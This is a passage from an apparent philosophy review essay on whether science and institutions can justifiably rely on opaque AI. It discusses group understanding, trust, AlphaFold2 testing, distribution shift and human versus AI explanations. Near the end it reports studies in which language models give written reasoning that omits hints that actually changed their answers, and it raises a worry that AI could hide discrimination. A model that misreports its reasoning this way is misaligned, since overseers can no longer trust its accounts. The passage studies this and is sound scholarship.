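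Boyd argues that a group can fail to understand something that its members understand. He imagines two historians, Celine and Tamika, who disagree about why Rome fell. Celine blames barbarian invasions and Tamika blames corruption, and either would have been enough by itself. Both partly understand what happened, but anyone who asked the pair for an explanation would get two conflicting answers.

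Boyd argues that a group can also understand more than any of its members. He compares two car repair shops whose specialists are equally skilled. In one shop, they trust each other and pass cars along in an orderly way. In the other, they work separately and keep rechecking each other's work. Either shop would fix a strange noise caused by a combination of brake and wheel alignment faults, but only the first could tell the owner what had caused it. Boyd concludes that the first shop understands the problem as a group, because its mechanics share a goal, rely on one another and know that none of them could achieve it alone. He adds that in a large laboratory, members need only rely on their own team, as long as the teams rely on each other.

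If the mechanics in both shops have noticed the same things, both groups have the same distributed knowledge, but only one group has put it together. The concept of distributed knowledge leaves out this difference. Boyd's explanation of the difference is less convincing. If the brake specialist and the alignment specialist trust each other completely and neither wonders how brake and alignment faults might interact, nobody will explain the noise. Boyd treats rechecking a colleague's work as a sign of dysfunction, but it is one way to find such faults. The first shop succeeds because its mechanics talk to each other about problems that cross their specialities.

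Some philosophers would also dispute that the shop itself understands anything. *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?* points out that people can divide up a mental task without the group having any mental states of its own. But a car owner doesn't need to settle this, because she only needs the shop to give her a correct explanation when she asks for one.

By that standard, a good climate laboratory often understands its model better than any of its members does. The tin market doesn't understand the price of tin, because the traders aren't working together to explain it and the canner has nobody to ask. The banks of 2008 didn't understand how losses would spread either, since each kept its dealings secret from the others. Like distributed knowledge, group understanding exists in only some institutions.

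### Heidari and Mohseni's defence of human understanding

Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, give the fullest recent argument that something important is lost when no human understands. They assume for the sake of argument that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than human researchers. Even then, they think people should lead research, because one of the aims of science is "durable, collective human understanding". They define this as a human community's shared grasp of how and why the world works, spread across its members and passed on to new ones. The community has to be able to explain, challenge and reject scientific claims. It also has to keep the skills to carry on without a particular AI system.

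Heidari and Mohseni take from Boyd the idea that a group can understand something when no member grasps all of it. They also credit him with a warning that group understanding becomes empty if no member has to grasp anything, but his worry was slightly different. He wanted to know how a group could grasp something at all if none of its members did. Heidari and Mohseni themselves add the requirement that the community be able to check and contest its claims. This improves on Boyd's account because it treats rechecking as a strength.

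Heidari and Mohseni consider the objection that scientists have always relied on things that only other people understand, as Hardwig showed, so relying on AI may be no different. The philosopher Ortmann has argued that relying on AI requires only that the AI be reliable. Heidari and Mohseni reply that when someone depends on a human expert, a member of the community still has the understanding, and others can question, contradict and hold that person accountable. If no human understands an AI system's output, they argue, the community's understanding has a gap. They say reliability may be enough for knowledge, but science also aims at understanding.

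They don't think counting the AI as a member of the community would fill the gap. Science serves human ends, they argue, and understanding serves those ends only when humans have it. They add that this would still be true even if AI systems could one day answer for their claims as scientists do.

Another objection is that scientists gave up some of their understanding long before AI. Most physicists couldn't work out for themselves the theory behind their own equipment, and most people who analyse data with a statistics program couldn't do its calculations on paper. Heidari and Mohseni accept that understanding is a matter of degree and that no community has all of it. They ask whether a practice makes a community more or less able to explain, challenge and carry on its own work, and they see two differences between AI and past losses. When people stopped doing a task themselves, the understanding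 usually passed to other people, such as specialists, toolmakers and teachers, whereas AI can take over a task without anyone keeping the understanding. Earlier tools also did one step at a time and left people to judge the results, while AI can do the whole job, including the checking that would have exposed its mistakes.

Heidari and Mohseni give the example of the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in the 1970s with a computer that checked more cases than any person could. Mathematicians argued over whether this was a proof or only showed that the theorem was true. According to Heidari and Mohseni, mathematicians came to accept the proof partly because people had designed the overall strategy and could understand both the strategy and the program.

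A proof produced by AI may have no strategy that anyone understands. In October 2026 OpenAI released a large set of new mathematical results from an internal model, many of them in a form that the proof-checking program Lean can verify. Mathematicians can use such a check to learn that a theorem follows without learning why. Heidari and Mohseni want researchers to label such findings in papers as verified but not understood, and to disclose when an argument depends on one. Researchers would then first try to explain the findings whose failure would do the most harm and those that many other findings rest on.

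Heidari says she supplied the points for the reply about lost understanding, Anthropic's Claude drafted the wording, and she then edited it. Their rules permit this as long as the two of them can defend every claim.

### Institutions that no member can explain

Heidari and Mohseni's reply about dependence works well for Hardwig's physicists, because each part of the charm experiment had somebody who understood it and could answer questions. It works less well for institutions that no member can explain. The traders who depended on one another in 2008 were human, but they had no expert to ask about how losses would spread. When people forget the purpose of an old law, the understanding passes to neither a specialist nor a machine. Heidari and Mohseni wrote that understanding "usually" passed to other people, and these cases are exceptions.

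They could answer that their principle counts against such institutions too. A society that can't explain its financial system can't easily correct it, as people found out in 2008. This position would be consistent, and it would fit their practice of judging each use of AI by its effects rather than by the type of tool. But the distinction would then be between systems that some group of people can explain and systems that nobody can, and both categories include institutions and AI systems.

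Heidari and Mohseni accept that people may sometimes rely on things nobody understands. They note that doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully understanding how it worked, and still use lithium without fully understanding how it works. They would let doctors give patients an AI-discovered treatment that had worked in clinical trials while researchers tried to find out why.

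Their point about checking is harder to answer with examples from institutions. When the rating agencies failed before the financial crisis, Michael Burry could still read the prospectuses himself. If everyone in finance had left that reading to AI systems for twenty years, perhaps nobody would have had the skill to do it. Heidari and Mohseni cite an experiment in which people learned to use a new programming library. Those who had help from AI later understood the library less well and were worse at finding errors, and they hadn't saved a significant amount of time.

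People can prevent this kind of loss, so it doesn't amount to a difference in kind. Heidari and Mohseni suggest that young researchers work without AI until they are competent, and that universities test them by having them defend their methods aloud. But they admit that money a laboratory spends on understanding results that already work can't be spent on finding new ones. A bank would face the same choice about training analysts to read prospectuses that its software has already processed.

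## Whether relying on a system that nobody understands can be justified

Someone who relies on a system that nobody can explain needs another reason to think it works. Heidari and Mohseni accept good results in clinical trials as such a reason for a medicine. The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen thinks science has always demanded something more than good results, and that opaque AI can't provide it. The debate that followed is mostly about science, which has unusually strict rules about when people may build on each other's work.

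### The person behind the instrument

Koskinen starts from the necessary trust view, which most philosophers who write about shared scientific knowledge accept in some form. Her argument has four steps:

1. Scientists depend on work that they lack the expertise to check.
2. This is acceptable only if they have good reason to trust someone who is responsible for the work.
3. Only agents who can answer for what they do deserve this kind of trust, and AI systems can't.
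4. If an AI system is essentially opaque, no human understands it well enough to take full responsibility for it either.

Scientists who depend on such a system therefore lack the trust that the view requires. Koskinen concludes that philosophers have no satisfactory account of what these scientists are doing, but she doesn't tell the scientists to stop using the system.

Step 2 covers more than fraud. Koskinen cites Torsten Wilholt's argument that scientists also have to trust each other's value judgements. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas gives the example of pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers, from a study of the pollutant dioxin, and disagreed about how many showed cancer. Calling a doubtful slide cancerous protects the public but may lead to a rule that industry doesn't need. Anyone who uses the pathologists' totals depends on how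 they weighed the risk to the public against the risk of needless regulation.

Scientists check each other's work instead of trusting it blindly. They keep records that others can examine later, and journals send articles to reviewers. But readers then have to trust the reviewers, and Koskinen thinks checking can never fully replace trust.

From this she concludes that a scientist is justified in relying on an instrument only if somebody trustworthy understands it and takes responsibility for it. This is a claim about justification, and she doesn't deny that a climber may feel something like trust in a rope. People who cross a bridge trust its engineers, and a biologist who doesn't know how her microscope works trusts its makers, who do. On this view, depending on an instrument one didn't understand meant depending on people who did, which isn't true of neural networks because even their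 makers can't explain them.

People have relied on instruments before anyone could adequately explain how they worked. In August 1609 Galileo took a group of Venetian senators up a bell tower and showed them ships through his telescope. By his account, it was two hours or more before anyone could see the ships with the naked eye. Nobody had an adequate theory of how the lenses did this until Kepler published one in 1611, after Galileo had used the telescope to discover four moons of Jupiter. Koskinen could reply that Galileo had made the telescope himself and could answer for how he used it. But for those two years, the best reason to trust the telescope was that the ships seen through it later came into plain view.

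### One agent made of a scientist and a machine

Some philosophers think that a person and a tool can together form a single agent. If so, colleagues might be able to trust a scientist and her AI system as a unit. Koskinen considers three accounts of how people and instruments work together and rejects this way of justifying reliance on opaque AI.

Ronald Giere held that the Hubble space telescope is part of a large system that produces knowledge, but that only the people in the system are agents, because only they can deserve praise or blame. This fits the necessary trust view as long as someone is responsible for understanding each piece of equipment, but nobody can fill that role for an opaque network.

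Orestis Palermos and Duncan Pritchard allow that a tool can be part of an agent if the human would notice when something went wrong. Koskinen replies that a scientist would notice an image classifier calling a seagull a toaster, but not a subtler mistake. The toaster example comes from an experiment in which Tom Brown and colleagues designed a small, brightly coloured patch that anyone could print. When they put it in a scene, image classifiers labelled the scene a toaster, almost regardless of what else was there.

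Andy Clark thinks even this monitoring is unnecessary, since people use their own memories without watching how they work. Koskinen accepts that this could describe how scientists use AI, but not that it would justify their trust. Someone who uses a familiar microscope without thinking can still stop and ask its makers how it works. Clark also says that people more or less automatically accept what a part of their own mind produces, whereas computer scientists keep testing opaque systems. And historians don't simply accept people's memories as evidence. But if scientists can correct for the failings of memory without knowing how memory works, it isn't obvious why they couldn't do the same for a neural network.

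### Scientists are opaque too

Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, distinguishes two things that taking responsibility for a system might require. The first is understanding everything inside the system that affects its output. The second is only designing, monitoring and controlling the system so that it follows accepted procedures and works reliably. Developers can do the second with an opaque network, and Peters thinks this is all that the necessary trust view requires.

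His example is a three-year-old boy. The boy's parents can't explain everything he does, and his brain is more complex than any AI system, but they are commonly liable for the damage he causes. This shows that people can be responsible for something they don't understand, but not that others are justified in believing what it tells them. The parents may have to pay for a neighbour's broken window, but that gives her no reason to believe what the boy says about who broke it.

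Peters has a better argument, which starts from Koskinen's own admission that researchers' thinking is partly hidden even from themselves. (On Crooked Timber, Schliesser makes a similar point about human minds in general.) If taking responsibility for a result required knowing everything that produced it, no scientist could take responsibility for her own results, and nobody could trust any scientist. Peters also worries that Koskinen's standard would let AI companies blame the opacity of their products whenever something went wrong.

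He adds that scientists often don't need opaque systems. When the data consist of clearly meaningful measurements, simple models that anyone can read often do about as well. That makes the problem smaller, but it doesn't solve it in cases where only an opaque system works well enough.

### What scientists can show each other

Koskinen replied in *We Still Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* (2024) that scientists don't have to reveal how their minds work, because they can publicly provide everything others need to judge whether a conclusion is valid. Peters quotes the paper at length in *Living with Uncertainty* (2024).

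Koskinen has no objection to scientists getting ideas from opaque AI, just as they might get them from a dream. The chemist August Kekulé said that he first thought of benzene as a ring of carbon atoms while dozing in front of a fire, when he saw a snake seize its own tail. Chemists couldn't check the dream, but they could work out how many different compounds a ring would allow and compare the number with what they found in the laboratory. Koskinen objects when the AI's output is itself the evidence, as when a network sorts a million images and the scientists publish the totals. In that case, she says, somebody must be able to explain the criteria behind individual classifications on request. She thinks developers are morally, and sometimes legally, responsible for making tools whose classifications they can't explain in this way.

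Peters replied that if "everything that others need" includes a true account of how the scientist reached her conclusion, no scientist can provide it. If it doesn't, opacity is no longer the problem. In his example, a radiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan can point to the plaques she saw, describe her training and cite her record of correct diagnoses. Similarly, developers can say how they trained a network and how accurate it is, and other software can highlight the parts of the scan that influenced it.

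The highlighting is a post hoc explanation, meaning that it is produced after the decision and may not match how the decision was made. Peters thinks developers can check it, for example by covering the highlighted area to see whether the network changes its answer, or by seeing whether several explanation methods pick out the same area. No single check is foolproof, but he thinks several together can justify confidence.

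A radiologist and a neural network are less alike than Peters suggests. A second radiologist can look at the plaques and make the diagnosis herself, even if she doesn't trust the first. She can do the same with the area the network highlights only if it shows something medicine already recognises as a sign of disease. If the tissue looks healthy to every doctor but the network is usually right, her only evidence is the network's record. Peters's argument is therefore most convincing where people could have done the work themselves. Networks are most useful when they find something people can't see, and in those cases the public evidence has to come from tests.

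Peters himself doesn't think that a good record is enough. He says that scientists can trust developers who make sure that their models are:

- accurate
- verified and validated by AI experts
- designed and updated together with scientific experts
- monitored, controlled and constrained so that they stay reliable
- accompanied by post hoc explanations that are understandable, plausible, consistent, and faithful and complete enough.

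He leaves scientists and developers to decide what "enough" means, depending on what is at stake in a study. He also thinks trust comes in degrees, so research that uses AI might deserve somewhat less of it than research by people alone. If he is right, the two differ only in degree. A hospital or a central bank could also meet or fail most of his conditions.

### Testing AlphaFold2

Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, goes further than Peters. He argues that people can rely on an opaque system even if there is nobody they trust to understand it, as long as trustworthy researchers have properly carried out tests that compellingly show it is reliable for the purpose in question. His example is DeepMind's neural network AlphaFold2.

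A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the chain easily, but finding the shape by experiment can take years, and they have no general theory for predicting how a given chain will fold. Zakharova (2025) reports in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* that the main public archive held about 170,000 structures in 2020, nearly all from experiments. By 2024 AlphaFold had predicted more than 200 million.

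Biologists test such predictions in a contest called CASP, which has run every two years since 1994. The organisers ask for proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out, or soon will, but have not yet published. They give competitors only the amino-acid sequences, so the competitors can't look up the answers. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental results, without knowing who made each prediction.

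The main score is called GDT_TS. The assessors lay the predicted shape over the experimental one and count how many amino acids are in nearly the right place:

GDT_TS = (P<sub>1</sub> + P<sub>2</sub> + P<sub>4</sub> + P<sub>8</sub>) / 4

Here P<sub>1</sub> is the percentage of amino acids within one ångström (a ten-millionth of a millimetre) of their true position, P<sub>2</sub> the percentage within two, and so on. If 70% are within one ångström, 90% within two and all of them within four, the score is (70 + 90 + 100 + 100) / 4 = 90. Researchers at the contest treated a score of 90 as equivalent to experimental accuracy, according to the AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project, a blog that doubts many of the claims made for AlphaFold.

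In the 2020 contest, AlphaFold2's median score was 92.4 overall and 87 for the hardest group of proteins. Two years earlier, the best median for that group had been below 60. The biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi wrote in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* that the result compelled the organisers to declare the problem solved for single protein chains. He agreed, although the result made parts of his own research obsolete. Hardwig thought laypeople could reasonably discount experts with a stake in the outcome, but these experts reached a conclusion that went against their own interests.

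The results were so good that the organisers wondered whether DeepMind had cheated. According to *Science*, one assessor, Andrei Lupas, therefore set an extra challenge, which was to predict the shape of a protein from a microbe. His laboratory had X-ray data on the protein but had failed for ten years to work out its shape from them. Using AlphaFold2's prediction as a guide, the laboratory made sense of the data within half an hour. Nobody had known the shape before, so DeepMind could not have obtained the answer in advance.

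A biologist who relies on AlphaFold2 because of CASP still has to trust the laboratories not to leak their results and the assessors to measure honestly. So Ortmann has moved the trust from the people who understand the system to the people who test it, which is less of a break with the necessary trust view than it first appears. Outsiders also need access to the system to test it. According to *Scientific slop*, DeepMind at first restricted access to AlphaFold2's successor, AlphaFold 3, and released the code only after pressure from scientists.

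Even excellent test results leave room for many mistakes. Suppose biologists checked 100 predictions chosen at random and found no failures. The true failure rate could still be about 3%, because at that rate a sample of 100 would contain no failures about one time in twenty. Across 200 million predictions, a 3% failure rate would mean six million failures. CASP's proteins aren't even a random sample, because the contest leaves out those whose shapes experimenters cannot determine.

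AlphaFold2 helps users judge its predictions by giving a confidence score for each part. But Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues (2024) compared its predictions with experimental data and found that some were wrong even where its confidence was very high. They recommend treating the predictions as exceptionally useful hypotheses.

Ortmann's example also leaves out the hardest part of Koskinen's argument. An experiment can reveal a protein's shape whatever anybody values, but whether a doubtful slide should count as cancer depends partly on which mistake is worse. Testers can still set a network to be more cautious, but to count how often it misses a cancer or raises a false alarm, they need an agreed answer to compare it with, which the pathologists did not have.

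### A record in place of an explanation

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek had worked out a more general version of this idea for computer simulations in *Grounds for Trust* (2018). They called it computational reliabilism. It adapts a theory of knowledge on which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer can explain the process. Koskinen reports that they look for evidence of a simulation's reliability in four places:

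- **Verification and validation.** Verification asks whether the program solves its equations correctly, and validation asks whether the results match the world.
- **Robustness analysis.** Scientists change the assumptions, or use a different model, and see whether the result survives.
- **History.** They look at how often similar simulations have succeeded or failed.
- **Expert knowledge.** Specialists judge whether the methods and results make sense.

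Each of these sources has to be reliable too. Measurements used to validate a weather model are no help if the thermometers are broken.

Koskinen thinks this account describes scientists' practice well, but she objects that it leaves out who is responsible. A defender could answer much of her objection by pointing out that people carry out the tests and can be held responsible if they lie about them or do them carelessly. Even then, nobody would understand the value judgements inside the system.

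If reliance on AI is justified by its record of success, AI may be unlike anything scientists relied on before. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that the principles behind scientists' reliance on deep learning (neural networks with many layers) are philosophically new. These networks resemble instruments in some ways and experts in others. But scientists rely on an instrument partly because of the theory that went into it, and on an expert because she has evidence, can reason about it and follows the standards of her field. Duede thinks reliance on a neural network can't rest on either basis.

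He may be right that AI belongs to neither category, but the price of tin doesn't either. It isn't an instrument built on a theory of tin, and no expert stands behind it. A manufacturer who uses it to forecast shortages can judge it only by how well such prices have predicted shortages in the past. Neural networks may be the first thing of this kind that science has relied on, but people already relied on prices in the same way.

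### Knowledge that no human has

Biologists who accept AlphaFold's predictions may still wonder whether they know the shapes of 200 million proteins. Zakharova thinks that three plausible claims can't all be true:

1. AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
2. An unconfirmed prediction is scientific knowledge only if it follows from a theory, law or mechanism that is itself scientific knowledge.
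3. Scientific knowledge can't be strongly opaque, meaning that no human has it or has any way to get it.

For Zakharova, a good record of predictions isn't enough for knowledge. If a guru kept correctly predicting which discoveries would win Nobel prizes, nobody would call those predictions scientific knowledge. If one lottery ticket in a million wins, a buyer knows her odds, but she doesn't know that her ticket will lose. Astronomers do know that Halley's comet will return in 2061, because they know the laws that govern its orbit.

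Zakharova keeps the first two claims and gives up the third. She suggests that AlphaFold picked up a principle of protein folding during training, and that science knows this principle although no human does. She relies on the philosopher Alexander Bird, who holds that scientific knowledge belongs to science as a social enterprise. For Bird, something counts as scientific knowledge if it takes the form of a claim, science has ways to filter out false claims of that sort, and it feeds into further work. A textbook in a library can therefore contain scientific knowledge even if nobody remembers what it says.

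But anyone who can read the textbook could find a mistake in it. Scientists have tested AlphaFold's predictions, but they can't review its supposed principle, because nobody can state it and it may not exist. Zakharova admits that AlphaFold might be using shortcuts that have little to do with how proteins fold, but leaves that question aside. Matthew Masters and colleagues (2025) tested AlphaFold 3 and similar systems on a protein that holds a small molecule in a pocket. They replaced the amino acids that hold the molecule there, so that it should no longer have fitted. The systems still tended to put it in the same place, which suggests that they had partly learned where such molecules usually go, not what keeps them there.

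It seems easier to give up the second claim and let some predictions count as knowledge because a well-tested method produced them. Zakharova objects that this only repeats that AlphaFold is reliable. But reliability is what matters to a biologist deciding whether to use a prediction. She can start designing a drug based on a prediction that is probably correct, as long as she tests the drug before giving it to anyone.

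Biologists seem cautious about AlphaFold in practice. The AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project cites a survey in which only 6% of structural biologists usually or always trusted its results, and adds that researchers are publishing more experimental structures than before. Zakharova, however, says most scientists who use AlphaFold take its predictions at face value.

### Testing an institution

CASP is possible because a program can predict the structures of dozens of proteins in one summer and other people can find out the actual structures. Some institutions also make many similar decisions, and outsiders can test them in much the same way. In 2015, undercover investigators from the US Department of Homeland Security tried to carry mock explosives and banned weapons through airport checkpoints. According to ABC News, they succeeded in 67 of 70 attempts. Passengers could not have learned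 this from their own experience, because hardly any of them try to carry such items through.

Courts are harder to test, since nobody has a list of who is really guilty. Samuel Gross and colleagues (2014) partly got around this by studying American death sentences, which lawyers keep re-examining for as long as an execution is possible. They estimated that at least 4.1% of people sentenced to death would eventually be cleared if they all stayed under threat of execution indefinitely. Ordinary convictions rarely get that much scrutiny, so their error rate is much less certain.

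Regulators test banking systems against hypothetical crises, because they can't put a whole system through a hundred real ones and count how many it survives. In July 2010 European regulators calculated how 91 banks would cope with a recession and a fall in the value of government bonds. Ireland's two largest banks passed, but the hypothetical crisis was too mild. That November the Irish government had to ask for an international rescue, largely because of what its banks had cost it.

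The other kinds of evidence that Durán and Formanek listed also apply to institutions, but less neatly. Researchers can compare countries with and without deposit insurance, as they might compare two models, but the countries also differ in many other ways. A currency that has kept its value for fifty years has a history of success, but it may have faced only two or three serious threats.

By this measure, AlphaFold2 has better evidence behind it than many institutions that people rely on every day. If relying on an opaque system required the kind of proof of reliability that CASP gives, much ordinary reliance on courts and banks would be unjustified. But people often rely on institutions because they have no alternative, and that can make it sensible to use a court even if nobody has shown that it is usually right.

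### When conditions change

A good record supports relying on a system only if new cases are like the old ones. Galileo's critics doubted that the telescope met this condition. Martin Horky, who looked through it in Bologna in 1610, wrote to Kepler that it worked wonders on Earth but was deceptive when pointed at the heavens, where it showed some stars double. Spotting ships at Venice couldn't settle the question, because it tested the telescope only on Earth. A theory of lenses could help, since it gives no reason for light from Jupiter to behave differently from light from a ship.

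People who know only the record of an institution or an AI system lack this help. The rating agencies had built their reputation largely on rating the bonds of companies and governments, and they judged mortgage securities using data from years without a nationwide fall in house prices. According to the FCIC, Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

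John Zech and colleagues (2018) found a similar problem in neural networks that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. They used X-rays from two American hospital systems, one where 34% of the images showed pneumonia and one where about 1% did. A network could identify which system an image came from more than 99.9% of the time, so it could use the source, rather than the patient's lungs, as a clue to whether she was ill. On new images from the same two systems, a network trained on both ranked a patient with pneumonia above one without it 93% of the time. On images from a third hospital, the figure was 82%. Ortmann's requirement that tests show reliability for a given context is therefore important, but a hospital can't always tell in advance whether it is a new context.

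Sometimes conditions change because people have learned how a system works. Banks that sold mortgage securities studied the rating agencies' models and put together pools that would only just qualify for a top rating. Brown and colleagues' toaster patch exploits image classifiers in the same way. In both cases, past success is a poor guide because it comes from a time when nobody was trying to fool the system, or when people were doing so less skilfully.

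The system itself may also change. *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* (Ferrario, 2024) treats trustworthiness as something an AI system has at a particular time, so evidence about last year's version may not apply to this year's. The same is true of a bank that has replaced its loan officers. But a hospital with its own copy of an AI system can keep using the old version until it has tested the new one on its patients.

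## Whether human decision-makers are easier to understand than AI

Courts, banks and hospitals act through people, who can say why they did something. A patient can ask her surgeon why he advised against an operation, whereas a hospital learns how a new AI system behaves mostly by testing it. If people's explanations are accurate, institutions have an advantage over neural networks that doesn't depend on test results. But psychologists have found that people can be wrong about their own reasons even when they are trying to be honest.

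### Explaining one's own choices

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking 52 passers-by in a shop which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When the interviewers asked why, nobody mentioned the stockings' position, and almost everyone said no when asked whether it could have mattered.

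Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often can't observe what causes their choices, so they rely on a plausible theory about why anyone would make that choice. In several of the experiments they reviewed, people who had only heard about a situation guessed much the same reasons as the people who had been in it gave.

In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. Each person saw 15 pairs, and in three of them the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. People noticed immediately in only 13% of these trials. Including those who later said they had suspected something raises the figure to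 at most 26%. In the other trials, people explained a choice they had not made. One man said he liked earrings, though the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any.

Later experiments extended the result to more serious subjects. For *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg gave 160 people a questionnaire about moral issues and secretly reversed two of the statements they had rated. Sixty-nine percent missed at least one reversal, and many argued fluently for the opposite of the view they had given minutes earlier.

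These experiments don't show that people are usually wrong about their reasons. The shoppers had no good reason to prefer one pair of identical stockings, and the people with the swapped photographs never got to explain their original choice. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), Adam Morris and colleagues found that people choosing between options with several features could often report fairly accurately how much each feature had influenced their choice. A loan officer who works through a list of criteria is probably more like these people, while a manager who hires someone on a first impression may be more like the shoppers.

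Language models make a similar mistake. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated roughly how large the sum would be, while another worked out that it must end in 5. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it said it had added 6 and 9 and carried the 1, as children learn to do at school. Like Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, it gave the explanation people usually give.

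In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), by contrast, Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained models to choose between options such as flats according to arbitrary preferences, and the models could report those preferences with some accuracy. Further training made the reports more accurate.

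### The argument against a double standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that it may be unfair to demand full explanations from AI if people can't fully explain their decisions either. In 2018 a committee of the UK House of Lords called it unacceptable to use an AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system could give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. Zerilli and colleagues reply that no judge or loan officer could meet this standard if it requires an account of the decision-maker's internal processes.

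A judge can say that a defendant's youth counted for more than his previous convictions, but she can't say how her brain came to weigh them that way. Appeal courts are reluctant to question her view of which witness to believe because, unlike them, she saw the witnesses. A judge may also decide what would be fair first and then search for a precedent to support that decision.

Zerilli and colleagues take their alternative standard from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways to explain what something does. People can explain a chess computer's move by its electric currents (a physical explanation), by its program (a design explanation), or by treating the computer as if it had beliefs and aims, which Dennett called the intentional stance. From this stance, the computer moved its queen because it "wanted" to protect its king. People normally explain each other in this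 third way. For example, they might say that Mary stays at home on Saturday because she is saving for a house, without mentioning her neurons.

Zerilli and colleagues think that explanations of AI decisions should take the same form as explanations of human decisions. A car insurer that uses AI might tell a customer that she would have qualified for the cheapest policy if no more than 10% of her driving had been at night. She could use that information, but she could not use a list of the system's weights. They want the standard for explanations to be stricter when more is at stake, whether a person or a machine is deciding. They also accept that holding AI to a stricter standard than people would probably be justified if AI could become much more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

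The insurer's explanation tells the customer what influenced the decision and suggests why it was right, but an explanation can do one without the other. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, argue that the second matters more, and that an algorithm should help people understand why its decision is correct. Suppose a loan officer dislikes an applicant's scruffy clothes but cites only his debts when she refuses him. Her account of her motives is incomplete, but the debts may still be a good reason to refuse. Her motives still matter if she would have lent to a well-dressed man with the same debts, and the applicant can't tell from her explanation whether she would have.

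### Whether AI needs a higher standard

Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* divides the argument into two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, the demand for more transparency is mistaken. Critics have attacked both premises.

Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argue in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* (2022) that explanations from the intentional stance are sometimes not enough. Their example is the Boeing 737 Max that crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had indicated that the nose was too high, so the stability software kept pushing it down. Engineers most needed to know that the software relied on a single sensor. Saying that the software "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to lower it leaves this out.

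Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that people should sometimes demand design explanations from machines, even though they usually can't get them from humans. Engineers can often examine and change a program's design, but nobody can do the same with a brain. People are also more responsible for the machines they design than for how other people think.

The Boeing software, however, followed a rule that its programmers had chosen. It was not a neural network, so the example supports high standards for engineered systems in general. Institutions also have designs that people can examine. After a second 737 Max crashed in 2019, a US House of Representatives committee investigated how the aviation regulator had let Boeing employees do part of the safety certification. Investigators could ask who had approved what without knowing anything about the employees' brains.

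Günther and Kasirzadeh's other argument is that some networks may have nothing inside them that people could describe as a belief. A network that recognises dogs might depend on a quantity such as

x<sub>1</sub><sup>7</sup> × x<sub>4</sub> × ∛x<sub>5</sub> ÷ x<sub>2</sub><sup>3</sup>

where each x represents the colour of one pixel. Nobody knows how to turn this into a belief about dogs. Another program might offer an approximation in words, but if nobody can tell what the original quantity means, nobody can check whether the words match it. Until someone can, they argue, people have to fall back on design explanations.

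Later research has weakened this argument but not refuted it. Anthropic's experiment with the pattern for "spider" showed that at least some of what happens inside a network corresponds to a word, though most of it still can't be read this way.

Hill accepts for the sake of argument that AI and people are equally transparent, but objects that their hidden processes differ in how dangerous they are. People's minds evolved slowly in similar environments, so their hidden processes are fairly stable, uniform and safe. AI systems change quickly, and companies train them on different data for different purposes. Someone who can't explain a decision to refuse parole still won't decide to turn the universe into paper clips, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of what an AI system with a badly chosen goal might do. Hill adds that AI might invent new forms of discrimination and new ways to hide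 them. A plausible explanation given afterwards would make both problems harder to notice.

Human decisions are less uniform than this suggests. In a 1974 study for the US Federal Judicial Center, Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge gave 50 federal judges the same 20 case files. For one man convicted of extortion, the sentences ranged from three years in prison with no fine to 20 years and a fine of $65,000. But even the harshest judge imposed a kind of punishment that everyone involved would have recognised. Hill's real concern is surprising errors that no human observer would make, as when image classifiers mistook a banana for a toaster because a printed patch lay next to it.

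His argument doesn't show that AI is different in kind, and he doesn't claim that it does. He says there might be no relevant difference if AI systems had changed as slowly as people and become as predictable. He also says people shouldn't entrust decisions to new kinds of humans who were as varied and unpredictable as AI. The same test would count against some institutions. The people who traded CDO-squareds had ordinary human minds, but the market they made was new, changed quickly, and was not safe.

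Peters, who used the opacity of human minds to defend AI in science, has also argued that human explanations have an advantage. He draws on philosophers such as Victoria McGeer, who think that people who give a reason also commit themselves to acting on it. Suppose a recruiter says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience. If she then hires someone with even less, her colleagues will accuse her of inconsistency. She therefore has an incentive to consider experience in later decisions, even if it had little to do with the first one. A separate program that explains a neural network's decisions has no such effect on the network's later decisions.

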